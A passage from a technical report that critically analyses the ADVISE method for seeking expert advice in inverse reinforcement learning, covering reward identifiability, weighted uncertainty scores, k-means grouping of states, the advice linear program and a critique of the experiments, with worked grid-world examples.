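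Suppose that on a 5 by 5 grid every demonstration runs along the top row and then down the right-hand column to the goal in the bottom-right corner. A reward of 10 at the goal and 0 elsewhere explains these routes. A reward that also subtracts 5 for every step into any other bottom-row cell explains them equally well, because the demonstrator never entered those cells.

When the robot is in the bottom row, three steps to the left of the goal, the best action without the charge is RIGHT, with a Q-value of 8.1 against 6.56 for UP. With the charge, the Q-value of RIGHT falls to 1.56, while UP stays at 6.56. If the learner has settled on the reward with the charge, its policy goes UP almost every time, and G is only 0.08. This confidence comes from choosing one of two rewards when the data didn't favor either.

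Even in a state that the demonstrator visited, the gap between actions may have no basis in the data. Ng and Russell already characterised the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an explicit form of this set for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Leaving out the step numbers, a reward belongs to the set if one can write it as

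r(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − A(s, a) × (1 if the demonstrator never takes a in s, otherwise 0),

where V is a function of the state and every A(s, a) is zero or more. The numbers A(s, a) are penalties for actions that the demonstrator avoids. The demonstrations establish that these actions are no better than the chosen one, but they don't establish that they are worse.

If a demonstrator always goes RIGHT in some state, at least two rewards fit. A penalty of 3 on the other actions gives the Q-values of state A, and a penalty of zero on DOWN gives those of state B. Metelli and colleagues observe that if the demonstrator is assumed to be optimal, it matters only whether the demonstrator ever takes an action, not how often. More recordings of RIGHT would therefore not help the learner choose between the two rewards. Ng and Russell's program chooses by maximising the margin, so it tends to make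 the gaps as large as the limits on the reward allow. A low G may then result more from this rule than from the demonstrations.

Some methods rule out near-ties by requiring a minimum gap between the demonstrator's action and any worse one. Metelli and colleagues show that with this requirement, an arbitrarily small error in the transition function can shift the set of fitting rewards by a fixed amount. When the only restriction is a limit on the size of the reward, small errors cause only small shifts.

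The arbitrary choice can also do harm later, when the robot uses the reward function in a new environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a slippery grid, where a robot that goes RIGHT is equally likely to land directly to the right or on either of the two diagonals on that side. One reward function gives a positive value for landing anywhere on the right. Another gives a negative value for landing directly to the right but offsets it with a larger positive value for one of the diagonals. While the grid is slippery, RIGHT is the best action under both, so observing more behaviour cannot distinguish them. Once the robot stops slipping, the second reward function makes LEFT the best action.

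The thesis proves that this problem arises whenever the two transition functions differ, even slightly, and the learner has no further information about the reward. A change in the discount factor has the same effect in almost any environment. These results qualify the argument that a learned reward survives a change in the environment's noise. The reward survives only if the learner happened to pick a suitable one from among those that fit, and a low G after the change is not evidence that it did.

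### When the demonstrations determine the ranking of actions

Stronger conclusions are possible if the demonstrator does not always choose the best action, because the frequency of the lesser actions then carries information. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a demonstrator who maximises the reward plus a bonus of λ times the entropy of the policy at each step. The best policy for such a demonstrator is a Boltzmann policy,

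π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ),

where the Q-values include the future entropy bonuses. This differs slightly from Odom and Natarajan's procedure, which computes ordinary Q-values and applies the Boltzmann formula only at the end. As λ approaches zero, the policy approaches an even split between the best actions.

Each reward now leads to exactly one policy, but a policy still does not lead back to one reward. To see why, write V(s) for λ times the logarithm of the sum in the formula, which is the value of being in state s. Taking logarithms gives λ ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The Q-value is also the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so

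R(s, a) = V(s) + λ ln π(a | s) − γE[V(s′)].

The demonstrations reveal π but not V. Belomestny and colleagues prove that every choice of V gives a reward that produces the observed policy, and that no other rewards do. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the corresponding result for tasks with a fixed number of steps, with exactly one reward for each value function. Changing V changes the reward by potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) reports that this ambiguity remains however rich the data are, and traces the result to work by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002.

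The ranking of the actions is nevertheless determined, because V(s) is the same for every action in a state and cancels out of any comparison:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = λ ln( π(a | s) / π(b | s) ).

If the demonstrator goes RIGHT 87% of the time and in each other direction 4.3% of the time, RIGHT is worth 3λ more than each alternative. When λ is 1, this matches the gaps in state A. Under this model, if the learner knows λ, the data determine both the order of the actions and the differences between their values. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves the same for a demonstrator who applies the Boltzmann formula to ordinary Q-values, and concludes that the data are then enough to rank all policies in that environment.

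An optimal demonstrator can show the learner at most which actions are best, and only by taking all of them. If RIGHT and DOWN are equally good but the demonstrator always goes RIGHT, the learner cannot tell that they are tied.

Assuming that the reward depends only on the current state can narrow it down. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* gives the condition under which such a reward is determined up to an added constant: no potential except a constant one may produce a shaping term that, in each state, is the same for every action. The ordinary grid meets this condition because a robot that runs into the edge stays where it is. A grid that wraps round at the edges and has an even number of cells on each side fails it, because if the cells are coloured like a chessboard, the robot changes colour at every step whichever action it takes. A bonus for standing on black therefore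 doesn't affect the robot's choices and can't be detected from the demonstrations.

Belomestny and colleagues instead select the compatible reward with the smallest average square over the states and actions that the demonstrator visits. Suppose a task has a single state, λ is 1, and the demonstrator uses the probabilities of state A. Every compatible reward is then 3 higher for RIGHT than for the other actions. The selected one is 0.39 for RIGHT and −2.61 for each of the others, which makes the demonstrator's average reward zero. They describe this step in the abstract as resolving the ambiguity, but explain in the paper that it only picks a standard representative. Nothing suggests that the demonstrator's true reward is the smallest.

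The standard representative gives the learner a definite target, and Belomestny and colleagues calculate how fast it can approach that target with limited data. Their procedure reverses the usual order of IRL by first estimating the policy directly, as behaviour cloning does, and then working out the reward from it. When the Q-values vary smoothly with the state, the squared error in the reward falls roughly in proportion to N^(−2β/(2β + d)), where N is the number of recorded steps, d is the number of dimensions of the state and β here measures smoothness. With β equal to 2, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as much data in two dimensions and about 11 times as much in ten. They prove a lower bound with the same dependence on N, so no other method could do substantially better in general.

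These guarantees weight each state by how often the demonstrator visits it, so the error in a rarely visited state can be large without affecting the average much. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that the reward can take any value in states the demonstrator never reaches. In theory this exception is small, since a Boltzmann demonstrator occasionally takes every action and would eventually enter every cell reachable from the start. But ten or twenty recorded routes will leave many reachable cells unvisited, and there the learner depends on what it has inferred from other cells.

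### How the demonstrations and the policy come apart

F and G would be equal in every visited state if the demonstrator followed a Boltzmann policy, the learner knew that policy's constant and used it for its own policy, and the recordings were unlimited. The learned policy would then reproduce the demonstrator's frequencies exactly, and smoothing would no longer affect F. In practice, the data are limited, the model of the demonstrator is at best approximate, and the reward links states whose frequencies are counted separately.

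Bajgar and colleagues' grid shows how strong these links can be. It contains cells of mud, water and lava, and the learner knows everything about the reward except the value of each terrain. A route that detours around one patch of mud is evidence about all the mud, so the learner may have a clear policy next to a patch that no demonstration came near. State A, for example, has no recorded actions, so F is at its maximum, but a reward inferred from other cells puts RIGHT 3 ahead. How far to trust that lead depends on whether the cells are alike, because if the learner has wrongly classed a patch of lava as mud, its policy there will be just as clear.

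The opposite happens in state B, where the demonstrator went RIGHT ten times out of ten. Suppose the cells to the right and below have the same terrain and lie on equally short and pleasant routes to the goal. Any reward based on terrain then gives RIGHT and DOWN the same Q-value, and recording more RIGHT moves in this state cannot break the tie. The demonstrator may go RIGHT first out of habit, or may have a reason that the learner's features leave out, such as a slope. In the second case, the tie is a fault in the learned reward.

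In state C, the recordings are evenly split between RIGHT and DOWN, and evidence from other cells makes the learned policy favor RIGHT. In state D, the learned reward matches the demonstrator's consistent mistake. Both the recordings and the policy therefore strongly favor DOWN, and neither F nor G gives the learner any particular reason to ask.

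## Adding the two with a weight

The demonstrations and the learned policy each reveal doubts that the other can miss, so Odom and Natarajan combine the two measures. Their Definition 3 gives each state s the uncertainty

U(s) = w_p F(s) + (1 − w_p) G(s),

where F(s) is the demonstration uncertainty, G(s) is the policy uncertainty and w_p is a number from 0 to 1. The subscript suggests "policy", but both the definition and the printed algorithm multiply w_p by F. A larger w_p therefore gives the demonstrations more say. The learner seeks advice where U is high.

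With w_p = 1, only F counts. The learner first asks about states the demonstrator never entered, then about those where the demonstrations are few or mixed. Because F stays constant, the learner could list all its questions before hearing the first answer. With w_p = 0, only G counts, and the learner asks about states where its current policy is least certain. Each question may then depend on the previous answer.

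### Which state comes first

Odom and Natarajan don't work out how w_p affects the choice of question. The formula and rankings below are this report's own and follow from applying Definition 3 to the four invented states A to D.

Take two states, of which state 1 has the higher F and state 2 the higher G. Their scores are equal when

w_p (F₁ − F₂) = (1 − w_p)(G₂ − G₁),

and solving for the weight gives

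w* = (G₂ − G₁) / ((F₁ − F₂) + (G₂ − G₁)).

Below w*, state 2 has the higher score. Above it, state 1 does. For C and B, for example, w* is 0.046 / (0.348 + 0.046) = 0.117. The scores at five weights are:

| State | w_p = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | w_p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no recordings, clear policy | 0.529 | 0.743 | 0.958 | 1.172 | 1.386 |
| B: consistent recordings, tied policy | 0.884 | 0.852 | 0.820 | 0.787 | 0.755 |
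| C: mixed recordings, small gap | 0.838 | 0.904 | 0.971 | 1.037 | 1.103 |
| D: consistent mistake, clear policy | 0.529 | 0.586 | 0.642 | 0.699 | 0.755 |

State B ranks first when w_p is below 0.117, C when it is between 0.117 and 0.522, and A when it is above 0.522. The choice of w_p therefore largely determines what kind of question the expert hears first.

D ties for last with A at w_p = 0 and with B at w_p = 1, and is last on its own at every weight in between, although it is the state where the robot most needs correcting. Any other rule in which a higher F and a higher G both raise the score would also put D last, because D has the lowest F and the lowest G of the four states (tied with one other state in each case).

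D can only move up if its F or G changes. Suppose advice about other cells shifts the learned reward, so that the Q-values in D go from 0, 3, 0 and 0 to 2, 3, 0 and 0. The policy there still favours DOWN, but G rises from 0.529 to 0.838, and D overtakes A at weights below 0.328. It is still behind B and C.

At low weights, the learner asks about B first, even though the expert's answer cannot improve the robot's behaviour if RIGHT and DOWN really are equally good there. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same point about an earlier method of choosing queries, noting that a state can remain ambiguous even with plenty of expert data and that queries there may then add nothing.

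### The case for the sum

The sum takes little computation. F requires only the action counts, which the learner tallies once, and G requires the Q-values, which value iteration has already produced to obtain a policy. A measure based on the reward posterior takes more computation because it requires considering many candidate rewards and usually solving the MDP for each. Odom and Natarajan's linear program returns a single reward, so their learner has no posterior.

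The sum also picks out states that one of its terms would miss. With F alone, B ties with D for last place, and with G alone, A ties with D. Any weight strictly between 0 and 1 ranks both A and B ahead of D. This is useful for A because its clear policy may be based on misclassified terrain.

The exact weight also matters less when the budget allows several questions. C is in the top two at every weight, and A overtakes B in the ranking at w_p = 0.360 and stays in the top two above that. So a learner with two questions would ask about A and C whether w_p was 0.4 or 0.9, as long as the first answer didn't change the policy much in the other states.

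### What the units of the reward do to the ranking

Only G changes with the units of the reward, so F and G are not on a common scale, even though both are entropies with a maximum of ln 4.

A change of units can therefore change the question:

| Q-values multiplied by | First choice as w_p rises from 0 to 1 | First choice at w_p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | C, then A from about 0.08 | A |
| 1 | B, then C from 0.117, then A from 0.522 | C |
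| 3 | B, then A from 0.522 | B |

With equal weights, the learner asks about A, C or B depending only on the units. (That A takes over at 0.522 in both of the last two rows is a coincidence.)

When the Q-values are tripled, no weight makes C the first choice, because C beats B only at weights above 0.590 and beats A only at weights below 0.401. Yet C has the second-highest F and the second-highest G, and it is the only state where both the recordings and the policy give some cause for doubt. A weighted sum can rank such a state below one that scores very high on only one measure.

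The same difficulty appears in an example from Odom and Natarajan's first, two-page account of the method (2015). They compare a reward of +10 at the goal and −1 elsewhere with one of +50 at the goal and −2 elsewhere to show that both make the shortest path to the goal the best policy.

But the two rewards give different values of G. In the bottom-row cell two steps left of the goal, with γ at 0.9 and each step earning the reward of the cell it enters, the first reward gives Q-values of 8, 6.2, 4.58 and 4.58, and G is 0.631. The second gives Q-values of 43, 36.7, 31.03 and 31.03, and G is 0.014. A learner with the second reward would regard the policy in this cell as settled, while a learner with the first would still be fairly uncertain about it.

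No fixed w_p can compensate for this, because changing the units alters more than G's scale. With very small Q-values, G barely differs between states, so the ranking depends almost entirely on F unless w_p is close to zero. With very large Q-values, G does little except identify ties.

### A weight is not a measure of influence

People who build league tables and development indices face a general form of this problem. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) studied six such indices, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings, and found that the weights rarely matched the variables' actual influence. They measured influence by how much the variance of the total would fall, on average, if one variable were held fixed. When the relationship is linear, this is the squared correlation between the variable and the total.

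Their introductory example is a dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administration, with a weight of one third each. If publications have a variance of 7, the other two have a variance of 1, and nothing is correlated, the squared correlation with the total is 0.778 for publications and 0.111 for each of the others. Giving all three the same variance doesn't always make their influence equal. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, their squared correlations with the total are 0.657 each, against 0.227 for publications.

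The same calculation for states A to D at w_p = 0.5 gives 0.64 for F and 0.10 for G. With the Q-values tripled, it gives 0.20 for F and 0.30 for G. This shows that two terms with equal weights can have unequal influence, and that changing the units can change which term has more. The four states are invented, so they are not evidence about real tasks.

Paruolo and colleagues explain that a weight sets a rate of exchange. At w_p = 0.75, the ratio of the weights is 3 to 1, so a rise of 0.3 in G makes up for a fall of 0.1 in F. They report that critics call such sums "compensatory", since strength in one dimension makes up for weakness in another. A learner seeking advice therefore cannot tell from U why a state scored highly. At w_p = 0.5, A scores 0.958 and C scores 0.971. A's score comes mostly from its lack of recordings, and C's from mixed recordings together with a weak preference in the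 policy. A learner that saw only the totals would treat the two states as nearly alike, although more demonstrations would be a sensible remedy for A and might not change C.

### Two terms from one set of recordings

The two terms also overlap because both come from the same demonstrations. Odom and Natarajan don't discuss how this affects the sum. If the learner has unlimited recordings of a Boltzmann demonstrator, and knows and uses that demonstrator's constant, F and G are equal in every visited state. The weight then doesn't affect U there, and the second term adds no information.

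With real data the overlap is only partial, but it can still mislead. In D, the ten recordings of DOWN make F low, and they also lower G by pushing the learned reward towards DOWN. The learner therefore counts the same mistake twice as a reason not to ask, whereas low values from two independent checks would be good evidence that a state needed no attention.

*Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) proposes an algebraic correction for correlated terms. The correction rescales every term to a variance of 1, then multiplies the intended weights by the inverse of the terms' correlation matrix. The total's correlations with the terms are then in exactly the intended proportions. In a simulated example with five terms, two were meant to share four times as much variance with the total as the other three. Ordinary weights achieved this when the correlations between the terms were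 nearly uniform, but not when they varied widely. The corrected weights achieved it in every case.

The correction could have an absurd result for F and G. Suppose their correlation across the states is 0.5. A score that consisted of F alone would have a squared correlation of 1 with F and 0.25 with G, a ratio of 4 to 1. Anyone who wanted a ratio of 9 to 1 would have to give G a negative weight, and the learner would then prefer states where its policy was clear. Paruolo and colleagues found a similar obstacle in their six indices. In most instances, the correlations meant that no set of non-negative weights summing to one could achieve the stated importance.

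The correction also changes only how much influence each term has. It cannot supply information that both terms lack, so it would not help with D.

### How to set the weight

Odom and Natarajan do not report a value for w_p or compare different values, and they say the uncertainty measure could be improved. The literature on active learning offers more guidance, because many of its methods also add two or more scores to decide which example a person should label. Most of its evidence comes from classifying texts or images, where labelling one example does not change a whole route through the task as it can in IRL.

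The easiest way to set the weight is by judgement. In *Multi-Criteria-based Active Learning for Named Entity Recognition*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2004) trained a program to find the names of people, places, organisations and proteins in text. They scored each candidate passage on how close it was to the program's decision boundary and how similar it was to other candidates. They normalised both scores, then gave the first a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4. On Odom and Natarajan's grid, a designer who trusted the demonstrator but had few recordings might likewise choose a high w_p to find the gaps in them. The designer would also need to fix the scale of the Q-values to know what the chosen weight meant.

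A second option is to tune the weight on tasks where the right answers are known. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *A novel active learning framework for classification*, object that tuning by cross-validation requires labelled examples before active learning begins, even though the purpose of active learning is to need fewer labels. In IRL, a designer could avoid this problem by tuning on simulated grids with a known reward. However, it is doubtful that the resulting weight would suit the real task if the real rewards are larger or the real demonstrator makes different mistakes.

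The best weight can differ from one dataset to another, as *Active Learning for Graph Embedding* (Cai, Zheng and Chang, 2017) found. The paper's program sorted documents in three citation networks by topic and chose which ones a person should label. To choose, it took a weighted sum of three scores: the entropy of its prediction, the document's closeness to the centre of a cluster of similar documents, and its centrality in the network. The best fixed weight for centrality, with the remainder split equally between the other two, was 0.3 in one network, 0.7 in another and 0.9 in the third. But the best and worst fixed weights differed in accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.02 in each network, as measured by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1.

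Cai and colleagues also dealt with the problem of units by replacing each score with its percentile, meaning the share of candidates with a lower score, and adding the percentiles. If the learner does this with F and G in states A to D, C is the first choice at w_p = 0.5 at all three scales of Q-values. This improves on raw entropies, but percentiles can exaggerate small differences. At the smallest scale, G runs only from 1.268 to 1.294, and percentiles turn these trivial differences into full steps in the ranking. They also don't entirely remove the effect of units, because rescaling the Q-values can change the order of the states by G, as it does for B and C.

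Zhao and colleagues also combine rankings instead of raw scores. Their method recalculates the weight of each criterion at every step from the current scores, so nobody has to choose the weights. In comparisons with other multi-criteria methods, all on classification tasks, they report 257 wins, 194 ties and 49 losses.

The third option is to change the weight as learning proceeds. Cai and colleagues give centrality a large weight at first because it depends only on the network, whereas the other two scores depend on a model that is still unreliable. They draw the weights at random at each step, from distributions that gradually shift towards the model-based scores. This improved macro-F1 over the best fixed weight in all three networks, from 0.660 to 0.669, from 0.811 to 0.812 and from 0.782 to 0.793. Their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the shift from that of the random variation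 in the weights.

The parallel with IRL is fairly close. F depends only on the recordings, while G depends on a learned reward that may be poor at first and should improve with advice. This is a reason to start with a high w_p and lower it later.

Another reason to lower w_p is that advice does not change F. Suppose w_p stays at 0.8 and an expert's answer about A makes the policy there completely certain. A still scores 0.8 × 1.386 = 1.109, above C's 1.050, so the learner would ask about A again unless it kept a list of the states it had already asked about. If w_p fell to 0.5 after the first answer, A would score 0.693 and C would score 0.971.

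Donmez, Carbonell and Bennett (2007), in *Dual Strategy Active Learning*, let the program's own estimated error determine the weight. Their method, DUAL, starts by multiplying two scores: the expected error on an example and the density of the data around it. When the estimated overall error stops falling, it switches to the sum

(1 − ε) × expected error on the example + ε × density,

where ε is the estimated error rate of a learner that chose examples by uncertainty alone. If ε is 0.3, uncertainty gets a weight of 0.7. As ε falls, its weight rises. On six two-class problems, with results averaged over four runs, DUAL had significantly lower error than the product rule after the switch. Donmez and colleagues also found that density and uncertainty seldom agreed on which example to choose, so the weight had a real effect on the selection.

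A counterpart for IRL would set w_p to the estimated share of states in which the learned policy picks the wrong action, but that share is hard to estimate. If the learner checks its policy against held-out demonstrations, a consistent mistake like the one in D counts as a success, and w_p falls too soon. The expert's answers are a better standard, but they come from states the learner chose because it was unsure, so the policy's error rate is probably higher there than elsewhere. DUAL has a similar limitation because it estimates ε only from examples a person has already labelled, and Donmez and colleagues accept that the estimate is inexact.

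Even with a perfectly timed shift, the learner would ask about the four states in a questionable order. It would ask about A while w_p was high, then C, and then B, where the answer may be worthless. It would reach the consistent mistake in D last, if the budget lasted that long.

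## Using the weighted measure to ask for advice: the ADVISE algorithm and its tests

A learner that asks about one state at a time soon reaches its limit on questions. Odom and Natarajan's algorithm, ADVISE (short for active advice-seeking), therefore asks about a group of states at once. In their example, a program learning to drive would ask what to do at yellow lights in general, not at one particular intersection. The expert might answer that braking is good and accelerating is bad, and leave out steering because the driver may be about to turn.

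The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Count the demonstrator's actions in every state, and run IRL on the demonstrations to get a first reward and policy.
2. Sort the states into groups by their action frequencies.
3. Compute the weighted score U(s) of every state, using the current policy for G, and combine the scores within each group.
4. Ask the expert about the group with the highest score. The expert names some preferred and some avoided actions for the whole group.
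5. Add the answer to the advice collected so far, and run IRL again on the demonstrations and all the advice.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the budget runs out, then return the latest policy.

Ideally, the learner would look for the set of questions that leaves the least total uncertainty, but the number of possible groups of states grows exponentially with the number of states. Odom and Natarajan therefore form the groups first, without considering uncertainty, and then rank them. They do not address how much advice is enough.

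### Grouping states by the demonstrator's habits

One answer applies to every state in a group, so those states should have the same best action. The learner doesn't know the best actions, so it groups states by how often the demonstrator took each action there. It treats these frequencies as the coordinates of a point for each state and groups the points with k-means, a standard clustering method. K-means places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

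Odom and Natarajan assume that errors are systematic, so they expect this to group similar mistakes together. In their worked grid, the three mistaken cells in the bottom row (12, 13 and 14) would ideally form their own group. The expert could then correct all three with one answer, by preferring RIGHT and avoiding UP, DOWN and LEFT.

Whether k-means finds this group depends on which wrong action the demonstrator takes. If the demonstrator goes UP in the three cells, they stand out, because UP is never the best action on an open grid with the goal at the bottom right. If the demonstrator goes DOWN, as in the invented state D, the cells have the same action frequencies as right-hand cells where DOWN is correct, so k-means cannot separate them. On a 5 by 5 grid, the right-hand column has four cells where DOWN is correct. If these were grouped with the three mistaken cells, DOWN would be correct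 in four of the seven, and an expert who answered for the majority would confirm the mistake.

More information about the states, such as their position, could prevent this. Odom and Natarajan say that such information is easy to add and that other grouping methods could replace k-means, but they use only the action frequencies because additional information isn't available for every task.

With larger groups, each answer covers more states, which suits an expert with little time, but those states are less likely to need the same advice.

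### How advice enters the linear program

*Guiding Autonomous Agents to Better Behaviors through Human Advice* (Kunapuli, Odom and colleagues, 2013) extends Ng and Russell's linear program to accept advice, and ADVISE uses this extension in every round. The paper treats demonstrator and advising expert as separate roles, although one person may fill both. A person makes mistakes when demonstrating a task in real time, but has time to think before giving advice.

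The program first needs the value of each state. Let r be the list of rewards, one per state, and let P* be the table of transition probabilities when the robot acts as the demonstrator did. The values v then satisfy v = r + γP*v. Solving for v gives

v = B r, where B = (I − γP*)⁻¹

and I is the identity matrix. Now let P_a(i) be the probabilities of each next state after action a in state i. The reward in state i is the same whichever action the robot takes, so it cancels when one compares two actions:

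Q(i, a) − Q(i, b) = γ (P_a(i) − P_b(i)) B r.

This difference is linear in r, which is why a linear program can handle it. Kunapuli and colleagues leave out the constant γ and solve the following problem:

maximise −Σ|r_i| + λ_t Σ ξ_i + λ_a Σ ζ_j

subject to

- (P*(i) − P_a(i)) B r ≥ ξ_i, for every state i and every action a other than the demonstrated one;
- (P_p(j) − P_q(j)) B r ≥ ζ_j + δ_j, for every state j with advice, every preferred action p and every avoided action q;
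- ζ_j ≥ 0 for every state with advice, and |r_i| ≤ r_max for every state.

The first constraint concerns the demonstrations. Its variable ξ_i is the margin by which the demonstrated action beats the best alternative, and λ_t weights these margins. A negative ξ_i means that, under the reward, another action is better than the demonstrated one in state i. Kunapuli and colleagues allow negative values so that the program still has a solution when the advice and the demonstrations conflict.

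The second constraint, on the advice, requires every preferred action to be at least as good as every avoided one. The margin is ζ_j, weighted by λ_a. The expert can demand a minimum gap by setting δ_j above zero. The constraint does not rank the preferred actions among themselves or restrict actions that the expert did not mention. Each of the three cells in the worked grid has one preferred action and three avoided ones, which gives three constraints per cell, or nine in all. The term −Σ|r_i| favours rewards that are zero in most states.

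Kunapuli and colleagues illustrate the effect with an extreme case, a demonstrator who moves at random on a 10 by 10 grid. Random behaviour averages over the available actions, so it cannot do better than all of them. Any nonzero reward would therefore only incur a penalty, and without advice the program returns a reward of zero everywhere. With advice about nine cells on the diagonal from start to goal, it finds a reasonable reward.

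### When advice contradicts the demonstrations

Odom and Natarajan set λ_t to 1,000 and λ_a to 500. With these weights, advice can be too weak to fully correct a demonstrator's mistake. In state D, for example, the demonstrator always went DOWN, but the expert prefers RIGHT. If the reward puts RIGHT ahead of DOWN by 0.1 in the units of the constraints, the margin ξ is −0.1, which lowers the objective by 100. The advice margin ζ is at most 0.1, which raises it by at most 50. So unless the expert demands a minimum gap, the best solution for this state taken alone is a tie between DOWN and RIGHT.

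Other states can still create the gap, because their margins depend on the same rewards. For example, a correct demonstration in the cell next to the goal favours a high reward at the goal, which also makes RIGHT more valuable in cells further from it. A positive δ would also create a gap, but Odom and Natarajan report no value for it. Kunapuli and colleagues used δ = 0 throughout, but in three of their four tasks they gave action advice ten times the weight of the demonstrations, so the advice would have outweighed the demonstrations in state D.

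The exact weights may matter less when the conflict is milder. Kunapuli and colleagues ran a test on the 10 by 10 grid with 30% noise in the demonstrations. The demonstrator was still right most of the time, so the demonstrations and advice mostly agreed. Behaviour changed little as long as both weights were between about 0.5 and 8, though very small weights led to useless rewards, such as zero everywhere.

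The final policy can also choose a different action from the one the expert advised. The values in B r are those of a robot that keeps acting like the demonstrator, mistakes included. In the worked grid, RIGHT from cell 12 leads to cell 13, where the demonstrator errs again, so the program undervalues RIGHT. Value iteration then recomputes the values for a robot that acts optimally under the learned reward, which can change the preferred action.

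### Average or sum

Odom and Natarajan's Definition 4 scores a group by the average of U(s) over its states, while their printed algorithm uses the sum.

Ranking groups by average or by sum can change which one comes first. Suppose w_p is 0.5 and one group has three cells like state C, with mixed recordings and a weak preference in the policy, so each scores 0.971. In a second group, the recordings are consistent and correct and the policy is clear, so each cell scores 0.642. The first group always has the higher average. Its sum is 2.913, which the second group exceeds once it has five cells, although nothing is wrong there. Smoothing contributes to this because it keeps F above zero in every state, so each extra cell adds to the sum.

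One argument for the sum is that the stated aim is to reduce the total uncertainty over all states, and an answer about a large group covers more states. But the sum treats all of a group's uncertainty as if one answer could remove it. Odom and Natarajan do not say which version they used in their experiments.

### What an answer does to the score

Since advice leaves F unchanged, it can lower a group's score only through G. Suppose there are four groups, made up of cells like A, B, C and D respectively, the learner averages, w_p is 0.5, and advice about one group doesn't affect the others. The learner asks first about C, which scores 0.971, and then about A, which scores 0.958. Even if the answers make the policy completely certain, half of each group's F remains in its score, so the scores fall only to 0.552 and 0.693.

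B comes next, at 0.820, with RIGHT and DOWN tied. If the tie is real, the correct answer is to prefer both and avoid LEFT and UP. At best, that answer removes LEFT and UP from the policy and reduces G to ln 2. B's score then falls only to 0.724, which is still the highest, ahead of D at 0.642.

The printed algorithm does not exclude groups it has already asked about. It would ask about B again, and a consistent expert would give the same answer, so the reward and the next question would stay the same. The algorithm would use the rest of its budget on B, and D would never get its correction. Elsewhere in the paper, Odom and Natarajan write that the learner ranks the groups and seeks advice in that order, which suggests that their program asked about each group only once.

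A correction can even raise a score. If the advice in state D produces the tie described above, with Q-values of 3, 3, 0 and 0, G rises from 0.529 to 0.884 and the score from 0.642 to 0.820. The policy improves because it no longer favours the mistake, but its measured uncertainty increases.

### The tests

Odom and Natarajan tested ADVISE on three simulated tasks and a real drone. They defined the quality of a grouping as the share of states whose best action matches the most common best action in their group.

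| Task | Set-up | Measure of success | Group quality | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WumpusWorld | 5 by 5 grid with obstacles that end the run, four actions | How often the robot reaches the goal | 94.2% | 25% |
| Sailing | 5 by 5 grid, two wind settings, three actions | How often the boat reaches the far dock | 91.3% | 33.3% |
| Traffic | 256 states, two intersections with four signal settings each | Waiting time of the cars | 69.58% | 6.3% |
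| Drone | Room with three waypoints, four directions | How often the drone visits the waypoints in order and reaches its destination | not reported | not reported |

In the simulated tasks, the demonstrator made systematic mistakes in certain states and took a random action about 10% of the time so that the demonstrations covered the state space. Each main result comes from 100 trials. The drone was hard to control precisely, and its demonstrations were noisy 40% of the time.

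In the simulations, Odom and Natarajan compared ADVISE with learning from the demonstrations alone, with advice about single states, and with advice about randomly selected states. They report that ADVISE did better than all three in every simulated task and improved faster than the single-state version as the number of questions grew. ADVISE was clearly ahead after a few answers, especially in sailing and traffic. Random advice was the only kind that didn't reliably improve performance as more was given. They plot these results as curves and don't state the size of the gains in the text.

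In the drone experiment, Odom and Natarajan compared ADVISE only with learning from the demonstrations without advice. The noisy demonstration flights were not enough to learn a reasonable policy, and advice made the drone more reliable. They take this as evidence that the method works in large, realistic tasks, but they also call the experiment a proof of concept, which is more accurate because the drone flew between only three waypoints in one room.

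The group qualities are well above the lowest possible values, but they do not show that the groups were right where the demonstrator erred. A quality of 94.2% on 25 cells means between one and two cells per trial were in the wrong group. If the demonstrator erred systematically in only two or three cells, the misplaced cells could be among them. In traffic, about 78 of the 256 states were in groups where most states needed a different action. The measure also rises with the number of groups, reaching 100% when every state has its own group, and Odom and Natarajan do not report how many groups they used.

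### Making the groups worse on purpose

To test how much performance depends on the grouping, Odom and Natarajan replaced k-means in WumpusWorld and sailing with ideal groups, each containing only states that needed the same advice. They then moved a growing share of the states into wrong groups. At a quality of 50%, half of the states were in the wrong group and received the wrong advice. Performance relative to the ideal groups fell in both tasks as quality fell.

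This is also the paper's only test of wrong advice. The simulated expert is always right about what is best for most of the states in a group, so its advice can be wrong only for the minority. A human expert may also misunderstand the question or be wrong about the task.

Earlier results suggest that such errors would do some harm. Kunapuli and colleagues combined perfect demonstrations with faulty advice in WumpusWorld and a driving task. They gave the learner lists of preferred and avoided states, and either removed or altered 10% of the entries. Missing advice did little damage because the learner could recover some of it from the demonstrations, but incorrect advice did more. The ADVISE learner has less to fall back on, since it asks for advice where it considers the demonstrations or the policy unreliable.

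### Grouping, choosing and adding

ADVISE combines several ideas, and the experiments do not isolate the effect of each one. The comparison with single-state advice tests grouping. Faster improvement per question is unsurprising there, because a group question yields constraints for many states instead of one. Whether grouping saves the expert effort depends on how hard the group questions are, which the experiments did not test with people. An expert may need longer to find one answer for several different intersections than for a single intersection.

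The random baseline tests how the learner chooses its questions, but it selects single states, while ADVISE groups them. When ADVISE beats it, both the grouping and the uncertainty measure may be responsible. A baseline that selects random groups would test the measure more fairly. The experiments also lack a baseline in which the expert chooses all the advice in advance, as in the work by Kunapuli and colleagues, although Odom and Natarajan claim in their introduction that the results favour their method over that approach.

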